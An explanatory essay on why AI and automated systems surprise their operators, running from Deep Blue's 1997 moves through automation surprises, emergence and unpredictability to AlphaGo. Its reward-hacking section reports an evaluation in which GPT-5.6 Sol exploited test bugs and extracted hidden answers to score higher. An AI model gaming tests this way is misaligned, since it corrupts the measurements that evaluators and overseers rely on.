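# Explaining unexpected machine behaviour: was it the AI, why did it act, and how did it get the result?

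## Five questions to ask about an unexpected result

When a machine does something unexpected, the people responsible for it have to work out whether the machine caused the event at all, what steps it took, whether it acted deliberately, how its internal workings produced the result, and what about the way it was made led to that result. Engineers faced these problems long before today's artificial intelligence (AI). The problems have become harder because the most capable AI systems learn their behaviour from data rather than follow rules that people wrote. The operator of a system is whoever runs or oversees it and has expectations about what it will do. Attribution is the judgement that a particular cause, such as an AI, a person or a fault, produced an event.

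The 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and the IBM computer Deep Blue is a useful first case because it contains two surprising moves with quite different explanations. The builders also later gave accounts of the machine.

### Deep Blue's two surprising moves

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 but lost the six-game rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a technical paper by the computer's builders, describes two main parts. A search, running on 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips, plays out possible sequences of moves and replies. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million positions a second. An evaluation function scores the positions it reaches by adding up values for about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns on it). The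 program plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent makes the strongest replies.

Kasparov already had a winning position in game 1 when Deep Blue, on its 44th move, put a rook on a square where it did nothing to delay defeat. Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) made the move famous. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, told Silver that a bug had caused it. Silver argued that Kasparov instead concluded that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence" (quoted in Boyd, 2015, a University of Houston broadcast). Campbell told Foo (2014), in the public-radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program was calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second switched to a completely different one. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind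 the move.

*Behind Deep Blue*, a memoir by the chip designer Feng-hsiung Hsu, supports the bug explanation. According to passages typed out in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, Deep Blue was about to play its rook to f5 and prolong the game, but played it to d1 instead. The same bug, in how the program handled its time limits, had made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. Joseph Hoane fixed it on the night after game 1. Robert Hyatt, who had proofread Hsu's manuscript years before, at first dismissed the idea of a random move as nonsense. By another participant's account, he had argued that the rook move might have been the best one available to a program searching incredibly deep, which is close to the inference that Silver ascribes to Kasparov. Hyatt withdrew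 his objection after the passages were posted.

In popular retellings, the machine could not settle on a move and fell back on a fail-safe, but Campbell and Hsu both say it had already chosen a move, which was then replaced. The developers' technical paper has a section on time control but does not mention the bug. The bug is still well supported, but the claim that it unnerved Kasparov is conjecture. Campbell called this his theory and told Foo that he did not know whether it was true. According to Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, Kasparov thought the idea ridiculous and denied that the move influenced his later play.

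Game 2 upset him far more visibly. On move 37 Deep Blue played a quiet bishop move to e4 instead of an attacking queen move to b6. Kasparov had expected a computer to take the material. He resigned in a position that the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists as possibly drawn. After game 3 he suggested in public that human players might have been making moves for the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report his argument that something able to find the bishop move could not have overlooked an easy draw a few moves later. They replied that Deep Blue searched deeply enough to see the merits of the bishop move, but the draw was slightly beyond that depth.

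Later reports often treat the two moves as one. In a 2012 *Wired* article, Klint Finley describes a single mysterious move, which some people place late in game 1 and others early in game 2, and attributes it to the bug. He also quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admiring how it defended "while ahead". Deep Blue was losing at the end of game 1, so Seirawan's praise must have been about game 2. The developers don't attribute the bishop move in that game to a bug in any of their accounts.

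### The five questions

Much of the confusion about the match comes from answering one question with evidence about another. Five need separating:

- Source: did the AI do it?
- Path: what steps did it take?
- Reason: was it deliberate?
- Computation: how did its internals produce it?
- Origin: what in its design or training led to it?

Kasparov's complaint about game 2 was about who chose the move. IBM did little to settle this at the time. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, the company released the detailed logs only after it had decommissioned the machine. Hyatt later gave the position to another chess program, Crafty, which also started with the queen move and changed to the bishop move within half a minute. That result shows that a program can find the move without a grandmaster's help, but not who chose it in 1997. Deep Blue's log is better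 evidence, though anyone who suspected IBM would have to trust a record that IBM had produced.

Even when we know where a move came from, we can still ask how it was reached, and Deep Blue's log helps answer that. In a copy that Hyatt posted, the queen move leads after the ninth and tenth rounds of search, each deeper than the last, with scores of 53 and 55. In the eleventh round its score drops to 32 and the bishop move overtakes it at 37. Schaeffer and Plaat describe the same reversal, but they say that Deep Blue spent roughly 15 minutes on the decision, while the log's time counter stops at 199, apparently seconds. Details like this are worth checking against the log even when accounts agree on the sequence.

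A complete path would not have revealed the reason. In both games Deep Blue changed its move late. An observer who saw only that it had switched from a rook move to f5 to a rook move to d1 could not have told whether the search had found something or the program had failed. For a chess program, "deliberate" can mean little more than playing a move because the search scored it highest. By that standard the bishop move was deliberate and the rook move was not. People readily assume there is a purpose when a strong opponent does something odd. If Campbell heard correctly, Kasparov's analysts spent a night looking for a purpose behind the rook move, which had none.

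Knowing why the machine made a move also doesn't explain how it computed that move. Calling the rook move an accident doesn't explain how a fault in handling time put the rook on d1 rather than another square. Someone has to trace the program to find out, and the bug lasted more than a month even though the developers had all the code. Campbell and colleagues write that debugging in general was "much more difficult" because the same position did not always produce the same run. The search divided its work among hundreds of processors, and small differences in timing changed which processor did what.

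The bishop move raises a similar problem. Schaeffer and Plaat say the queen move's score fell because the move won material but gave Kasparov too much positional compensation. Hyatt argues that it never won a pawn and that the issue was entirely tactical. Both explanations fit the log, because a drop from 55 to 32 does not show which of the 8,000 features changed.

The question of origin is why the machine had those workings at all. Hsu answers it for several episodes in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). Before the rematch, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the machine daily to look for weaknesses. He showed the team that lining up pieces behind a closed file and opening it later can be better than occupying an open file at once. Hsu built a bonus for this into the new chip, and he credits it with the slow pressure that wore Kasparov down in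 game 2. The technical paper also describes as critical in that game a feature that gave rooks partial credit for files behind pawns able to capture.

In another episode, a tuning process shortly before the match suggested that the machine undervalued king safety, so the team raised those values. Hsu recalls that they raised them so far that bad positions all hit the same ceiling, and the program could no longer tell a very bad king position from an extremely bad one. He connects this with Deep Blue's strange play around its own king in game 1, and credits the high values for the sustained attack that won game 6. The technical paper reports what may be the same change, an increase in the values for the pawns sheltering the king, but mentions only some evidence of improved play. Inspecting the chip would have revealed the ceiling, but explaining how the values reached it requires the history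 of the tuning.

### Why nobody writes a language model's rules

Deep Blue's makers could say who came up with the idea about closed files because people had supplied most of the machine's chess knowledge. Campbell and colleagues say they created or tuned the large majority of features and weights by hand. A weight was the number of points a feature was worth. Each of the roughly 8,000 features stood for something in chess, such as a trapped bishop or a doubled pawn, though so many were difficult to balance together.

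A language model also runs on weights, but they arise differently. The model takes in a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It does this with a large network of simple arithmetic units, and the weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. A large model has billions of weights. They usually start as random values, so the model's predictions are worthless at first.

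Training changes the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, a program feeds the model text and compares its prediction with the token that actually follows. A loss function turns the error into a number. If the model gave the correct token probability *p*, the usual loss is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The explainer on surprising AI behaviour from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that confidently continues "to be or not to" with "the". The loss is high, and the training algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to it and adjusts each one slightly to make "be" more likely next time. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text.

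A model that has only been pre-trained can continue text, but it has not been trained to decline harmful requests or work through problems. Post-training adds that training. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or a series of actions, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people's judgements of the answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Pre-training provides the correct next token at every step, whereas a reinforcement-learning score can cover a whole attempt without showing which steps earned it. The model may therefore arrive at a method that nobody demonstrated or had in mind.

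Developers therefore write the training program, lay out the network, choose the data and define the score, but they do not write the behaviour. No line of code specifies how the finished model answers a particular question, and no weight has a label like "trapped bishop". Anyone who holds the model can read all its weights and still not know what they do together, a problem that Deep Blue had only to a small degree. CSET reports a case from April 2026 in which two post-training processes together left OpenAI's GPT models strangely preoccupied with goblins, without any developer having to write a rule about them.

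### Agents, transcripts and benchmarks

The weights are also only one part of the system a user interacts with. Ordinary software picks each token, often by sampling among the likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. This software usually also supplies a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user may never see. CSET mentions a period when the chatbot Grok kept producing conspiracy claims about South Africa because someone had sabotaged its system prompt. A user who attributed the claims to Grok's training, or to the AI alone, would have missed that a person had changed its instructions.

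An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The code around the model, called the scaffold, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results, and the model then produces its next action. CSET judges that the scaffold can affect an agent's behaviour as much as the model does. The transcript is the stored record of the agent's messages, actions and tool outputs, and it is the natural place to look for the path the agent took to its result.

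Many transcripts also contain a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Unlike Deep Blue's log, which printed the scores the program was comparing when it chose its move, a chain of thought is more text from the same network. It is a useful clue to the model's reason, but it may or may not match the process that produced the answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. It records whether the results were right but usually gives little information about how a system reached them. CSET describes a diagnostic model, trained on chest X-rays, that learned to judge the risk of disease from watermarks identifying the hospital. That model could score well on a benchmark of images from the same hospitals without having learned to read an X-ray.

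## Why operators are surprised by what their systems do

Deep Blue's bishop move in game 2 shocked Kasparov, but someone reading the machine's log as it ran would probably have found the move unremarkable. Whether an event is surprising depends on the observer's model of the system, which is whatever that person uses to predict what the system will do, from a full specification to a rough sense of how it usually behaves.

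### Measuring surprise

Information theory gives surprise a number. If an observer gave an event probability *p* before it happened, the surprise to that observer is

−log₂ *p*

and the unit is the bit. An event that the observer thought certain carries 0 bits. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, and every further halving of the probability adds another. The training loss of a language model is the same quantity, usually in natural logarithms.

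Suppose the controller of a pumping station closes a valve during the night. The operator has never seen it do this and would have put the chance at 1 in 1,000, so for him the action carries about 10 bits of surprise. An engineer who helped to build the controller knows of a maintenance mode that the operator's display does not show. She would have put the chance at 1 in 4, which is 2 bits. The difference of about 8 bits comes from the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 250. That ratio also measures how strongly the event supports her model over his, so anyone who had thought the two models equally likely to be right should now favour hers by 250 to 1.

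The calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities used in it. Operators seldom write theirs down in advance, and an estimate made afterwards is unreliable because the person already knows what happened. The result also depends on how the event is described. "The controller closed a valve" is more probable than "the controller closed valve 7 at 3.12", so it carries fewer bits. When *p* is zero, the formula gives infinity, which in practice means the operator's model did not include the event.

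### Hidden modes and operators out of the loop

The valve example is an automation surprise, an action by an automated system that its user did not expect. Much of the evidence on automation surprises comes from airline cockpits. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA, Woods and Sarter (1998) also count it as a surprise when the autopilot fails to do something the crew expected. They list questions that pilots ask when describing such incidents, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

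A mode is a setting that changes what a system does with the same input. Pilots can select the wrong mode, but an autopilot can also change mode without a direct command, because of earlier inputs, its internal logic and sensor readings. Woods and Sarter call this an indirect mode change. It leaves the crew with a wrong idea of what the autopilot will do. Crews generally discover this from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, when it flies past the point where it should have begun to descend or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

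According to Woods and Sarter, such surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The first condition holds for any AI agent that takes many steps between instructions.

An operator's understanding can also decay. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined what happens when designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave a person to watch the rest. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who only monitors the plant does not build up that picture and has to make decisions in an emergency with minimal information, a problem known as being out of the loop.

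Operators can't prevent these surprises just by watching more closely. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

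Bainbridge also identified a problem that operators cannot fix by paying more attention. If a computer makes decisions faster than an operator can, and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. She argues that this task is impossible if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

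These accounts blame the design of the whole system, but Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more of the blame on the operator. They argue that people come to trust automation too much and stop checking it. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) tested this explanation against a sensemaking account, in which operators fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large. They used questionnaire responses from 200 airline pilots, 180 of whom described a recent automation surprise.

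Operators can evidently know about a mode and still be surprised by it if they don't have it in mind at the time. One pilot described programming a new approach into the flight computer while already on an approach. In one navigation mode, the aircraft can then turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot said it was clear why this happens, but that "a fraction of a second you are still surprised".

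De Boer and Dekker reasoned that if over-trust were the cause, pilots would lose trust after a surprise, and an alarm or a colleague would often alert them to it. But 59% of the 180 pilots reported no change in trust, and 89% of those who answered the question on discovery said they had noticed the surprise themselves. Both results fit the sensemaking account better, though they are self-reported, and De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that people may prefer to remember having caught a problem on their own.

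The evidence on causes is weaker than the paper suggests. Pilots could name several causes per event, and they named 315 across 180 events. In 63% of events they named a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker interpret this as a lack of understanding, because real malfunctions are rare in aviation. That is plausible, but the pilots did not say it. The paper also reports lack of knowledge at 19% and too much trust at only 12%. However, the 12% is 38 mentions out of 315 causes, which would be 21% of the 180 events. If the 19% is a share of events, as the 63% is, then pilots named too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. Lack of knowledge did rank higher in a separate question about surprises in general, but only by 3.1 to 2.9 on a six-point scale.

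De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, use the same survey to estimate that each pilot has about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the reported cases put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex control modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

### Failures that combine

An operator can understand every part of a system and still fail to predict what the parts will do together. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He used the terms "system accident" and "normal accident" for an accident in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Perrow argued that two conditions make such accidents likely: interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that are hard to trace, and tight coupling, where one failure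 quickly leads to the next and leaves little chance to stop it. Safety equipment can make these accidents more likely because it adds parts that can interact.

A particular accident can be very surprising even when some accident is fairly likely. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a plant has 100 components and an accident happens only when three of them fail together. There are 161,700 possible sets of three. If each set independently has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an accident in a given year, any particular accident would carry about 23 bits of surprise. But the chance of at least one accident would be about 1.6% a year and nearly one half over 40 years, so an engineer who rightly dismissed each combination as unlikely could still be wrong to think the plant safe.

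Perrow classed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as this type. He argued that complex systems will inevitably have multiple faults that planners cannot prevent and operators cannot immediately understand. Calling such accidents normal does not mean they are frequent. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations point to complex systems with good safety records. Woods and Sarter attribute the rarity of such accidents in aviation partly to skilled people who usually interrupt the sequence of events early.

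One can object to Perrow that investigators find warning signs so often that the accidents must have been foreseeable. The review board for Apollo 13, the 1970 Moon mission that lost an oxygen tank in flight, blamed the accident on an unusual combination of mistakes together with a "somewhat deficient and unforgiving design", not on chance. Officials who reviewed the procedures before the flight had not recognised that overheating could damage the tank.

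The same board also recorded why officials had missed the problem. Many did not know that the tank's heaters had run for an extended time, and they might reasonably have expected its thermostatic switches to protect it. An investigator traces one path back from the damaged tank, but the people reviewing procedures beforehand faced every possible path. Woods and Sarter describe outsiders with complete knowledge of an accident asking how the crew could have missed critical information. They treat this reaction as a sign that the accident developed gradually from a minor event, through a series of misjudgements by the crew and the automation together.

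Still, not everyone can be excused on the grounds that the accident was obvious only in hindsight. Somebody knew about the heaters, so the surprise came partly from information not reaching the people who needed it. A fair test of whether an accident was foreseeable would use a well-informed person's earlier estimate of how likely that type of failure was, but few organisations have a record of such estimates.

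### Objectives that leave something out

Operators can also be surprised when every part works and the system does exactly what its scoring rule rewards. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Suppose an operator asks an agent to repair a program. The agent earns 10 points for each of ten tests the program passes and loses 1 point for each hour of computing.

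| Action | Tests passed | Hours | Score | Use to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 3 | 0 | 30 | None |
| Repair the general fault | 9 | 6 | 84 | Works on nearly all inputs |
| Store the ten expected answers | 10 | 1 | 99 | Works on ten inputs |

The operator wants the repair, but storing the answers scores 15 points more. If the agent tries both during training, reinforcement learning will make it more likely to store the answers. This requires no malfunction and no intent to deceive. The operator is surprised because he thinks of the task as having a purpose that the score leaves out. Someone who had read only the scoring rule might have predicted the result.

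A penalty helps only if the operator catches enough of the programs that store answers. Suppose he deducts 50 points each time he catches one. If he catches a fraction *q* of them, the average score for storing answers is 99 − 50*q*, which falls below 84 only when *q* is greater than 0.3. An operator who catches one case in five would still be rewarding stored answers, and he would see fewer cases than occur.

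The problem is older than today's language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects examples of it from digital evolution, in which programs vary and compete over many generations. The problem now affects attempts to measure the most capable systems. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The set contains more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

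METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In some attempts, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

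The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model and its attempts are the same. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody observed. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains the very wide interval.

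METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions or tone. The cheating rate may not be a fixed property of the model, since METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can influence it.

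### Abilities that appear with scale

A new model's abilities can also surprise its developers. Pre-training loss falls smoothly and predictably as they increase a model's size, data and computing power, but performance on a particular task may not improve as predictably. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to a certain scale and then rises well above that level, so someone extrapolating from the smaller models would predict no improvement.

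On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero until they reached 13 billion weights, when performance jumped. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on the model family and its training as well as on the task.

In another example, experts forecast wrongly. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a different type of network. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later succeeded without such a change, at 540 billion weights.

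Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A benchmark that requires an exact match gives credit with probability *p*¹⁰, which is about 0.1% at *p* = 0.5, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. The model may be improving steadily at individual tokens while its score on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. The size of the test also matters, because at *p* = 0.5 a test with 100 questions would most likely record no correct answers.

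Single-token answers can show a similar jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a hidden score that rises gradually with scale *s*, as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*. The benchmark records a success only once *z* passes a threshold. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the right option can rise for a long time before it overtakes that of a wrong one. But the average over many questions jumps sharply only if most of them cross their thresholds at similar scales.

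The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring by exact match can make gradual progress look like emergence. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was improving even while the models' scores were near random. But they considered metrics without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because classification tasks also showed jumps. They also couldn't predict from the loss at what scale a jump would occur.

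Later work has not settled the matter. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, on which performance jumps even under metrics that give partial credit. This is evidence against the simplest version of the metric explanation but does not refute the broader version, because a metric can give partial credit and still fail to reflect small improvements in token probabilities. For example, the translation result used BLEU, which scores the overlap between a translation and a reference text, and Wei and colleagues found that BLEU could stay flat while the loss improved.

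The definition of emergence also depends on what researchers have already seen. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) gives the example of a world where people had only ever trained large models. They would never have seen small models fail, so they could not call the same abilities emergent. On this view, the word partly describes the observer's expectations.

A smooth underlying curve helps an operator only if someone knows which quantity to track and can extend it accurately. In the ten-token example, a forecaster who predicts *p* = 0.90 when the true value is 0.95 will expect 35% of answers to be right, but 60% will be. A person who relies on whole answers still experiences the jump, even if it is an artefact of the metric.

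According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), reliably predicting how performance on particular tasks will scale is still a challenge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers disagree about how unpredictable jumps in performance are, and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. It also reports that performance at adding large numbers jumped, without a larger model, when people prompted models to work step by step. An operator's understanding of what a model can do may therefore become outdated when somebody finds a better way to prompt it.

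The most optimistic recent result comes from small models. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) monitored internal changes known to precede an ability to predict when it would appear in individual training runs. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs almost perfectly by when the ability would appear, but typically gave only 50 training steps of warning. In one test, Howe blocked the ability from developing, and an internal warning sign used alone raised a false alarm in all ten runs. Combining signs according to the known mechanism removed the false alarms. The method works only for abilities that researchers have already named and whose precursors they understand, and Howe does not claim to have shown that it works on frontier models.

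## Foreseeing a result without foreseeing the method

Howe's warning signs, like other forecasts of emergent abilities, are about whether a model will be able to do something. An operator could not tell from even a correct forecast how the model would do it. Someone playing a much stronger chess program can be nearly certain of losing and still have little idea where the program will move next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, discussed this situation in two blog posts in October 2008. In one of his examples, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't tell which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can predict that they will arrive. He needs to know that the friend wants to get him there and can find the way, but not the route or even where they start. Similarly, someone who believes that Kasparov is the better chess player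 can predict little about his next move but can expect the game to end in one of the many positions in which he wins.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI safety, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An editor had told Vinge that no one could write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. As a program becomes more capable than its observer, the observer grows less sure of the program's exact actions and more sure of the outcome.

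### The same odds, opposite conclusions

Predicting a game's outcome without predicting its moves sounds odd, because the moves produce the outcome. Arbital explains how this is possible by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each turn, an observer writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities, so the observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs. A strange-looking move with a probability of 1% carries 6.6 bits of surprise whichever program plays it.

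The observer should nevertheless react in opposite ways to a strange move from Deep Blue and one from RandomBlue. Deep Blue plays a move only if its search scored that move above all the others, including the one the observer thought best. A strange move from Deep Blue is therefore evidence that the move is better than it looks. RandomBlue plays a strange move because of a random draw, so the move is probably as bad as it looks. The probabilities for single moves leave out the observer's knowledge that Deep Blue selects moves for their effect on the result.

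This inference fails if the program is not working as the observer believes. Deep Blue's rook move in game 1 came from a bug, so it was closer to a move by RandomBlue.

A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a thread reopening discussion of one of Yudkowsky's posts, objects that a process can have unpredictable steps and a predictable outcome without intelligence. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will be between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. That is true, but we can calculate the coin's result from the probabilities for single tosses, while the probabilities for single moves are not enough to calculate whether Deep Blue will win.

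A thermostat is a better counterexample. It can hold a room at 20°C even though nobody can predict when it will turn on the heating without a weather forecast. So foreseeing a result without foreseeing the method doesn't require the system to be intelligent. The system has to adjust its actions towards a result and be capable enough to reach it, and the observer has to be right about both. Deep Blue was built to win in 1996 too, but it wasn't capable enough and lost that match. An observer can also be wrong about which result a trained model is heading for. In reward hacking, for example, an agent may reliably pursue a high score while its operator expects a working program.

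### Testing the premises

Yudkowsky later repeated the argument with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a player could predict every move the program would make, the player could play as well as the program by making those moves.
2. The player cannot play as well as the program.
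3. Therefore the player cannot predict every move.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues by contradiction that no person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which it defines as a system smarter than any person. According to the paper, a person who could accurately predict those decisions could also make them, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

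One objection is that anyone with a copy of a program can predict its moves by running it. A reader commented on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* that a person could in theory work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. At one position a second without rest, a person would need four years to reproduce one second of Deep Blue's longer searches, and about 720 years to reproduce three minutes. A second machine would make the prediction practical, though it might not match exactly, because small differences in timing made Deep Blue's runs vary.

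A person with a copy of Deep Blue can play as well as Deep Blue, so the claim that the player can't is false in this case. It is still true that predicting every move would let the player play equally well. Arbital's version of the principle avoids the problem because it covers only prediction without machine aid. Yampolskiy's proof has no such limit. It needs one because copying a machine's decisions does not make a person as smart as the machine.

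For an operator, simulation means running a copy of a system to see what it will do. This is easier with a chess program, which needs only a position, than with an agent, which needs surroundings that respond as the real ones would. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem does not rule out proving this for a particular program.

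The argument also allows a great deal of partial prediction, since it rules out only the player predicting every move. If an amateur had a 90% chance of predicting each move, independently of the others, the chance of predicting all 40 moves in a game would be about 1.5%, which is consistent with the conclusion. The amateur could still be a much weaker player, because one bad move in ten is often enough to lose. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than random.

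Whether a person can play as well as the machine depends on the domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Operators can use this by restricting a system's actions. If an agent can only approve or refuse a payment, its operator may not know which it will do but can prepare for both.

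The restriction has to hold in practice, though. Arbital notes that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world, where a program might have options its designers never considered. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests is a modest example.

An operator can know that a system will never take a certain action without knowing which action it will take. For example, a programmer can't predict a chess program's moves, but can write it so that it never considers an illegal one. Yampolskiy's proof therefore does not establish his conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility".

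Yampolskiy himself reviews arguments for this kind of prediction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested predicting much about a world run by superintelligences from their values. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. Both suggestions are compatible with the proof because they concern outcomes and limits rather than exact actions. Safety depends largely on such outcomes and limits, but whether anyone could establish them for a superintelligence is a separate, harder question.

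An observer cannot reverse the argument and infer superior intelligence from a surprising strategy. Arbital points out that a less competent system can also be unpredictable if it searches possibilities that people find hard to handle. It suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description.

### The air conditioner in the eleventh century

People can often understand a method they didn't think of once somebody shows it to them. But some methods rely on facts they don't know, and a description alone is not enough for them to understand these.

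Arbital illustrates the difference with people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They could see why running cold river water over nearby surfaces would work, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. The machine heats a gas by compressing it, releases that heat outside, and then cools the gas by letting it expand. Without knowing how pressure affects temperature, they would have no reason to expect cold air. Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent that can win by methods like this.

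The thought experiment appears to come from an entry on Arbital. Yampolskiy quotes the entry's definition from a copy he retrieved in May 2019, but stops just before the comparison between centuries. He also quotes a related entry that compares the tenth century with the twentieth. Yudkowsky told the story again in the Q&A after his 2023 TED talk. In his version, the people receive a design detailed enough to build from but are still surprised when cold air comes out. They know every step of the method but can't foresee the result, which is the reverse of the passenger's position on the way to the airport.

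This matters when an operator reviews an agent's plan before approving it. A complete description may be enough to judge the plan if it relies only on facts the operator knows. Otherwise, the operator could read and approve every step without realising what the steps will do together. Testing can help, since the builders of the air conditioner could feel that the air was cold without knowing why. But testing requires switching the machine on, at least on a small scale.

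The distinction also depends on what the observer knows. The builders could follow the sketch as a plan if someone taught them how pressure affects temperature. People will lack the necessary facts more often in some subjects than in others. The Arbital material that Yampolskiy quotes gives human psychology as an example of a subject with many unknowns, and chemistry as one where people know enough to say that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

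### AlphaGo's move 37 and AlphaZero's concepts

Board games are a useful test because both players know the rules and can see the whole board. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the leading professional Lee Sedol at Go. On move 37 of game 2, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Professionals generally avoided this so early in a game because it lets the opponent take territory along the side, and commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. DeepMind said that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move, but AlphaGo's search still chose it.

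AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to understand the move, which gave up territory at the side for influence in the centre. As with the river water, experts had dismissed a possibility that they could follow once they saw it.

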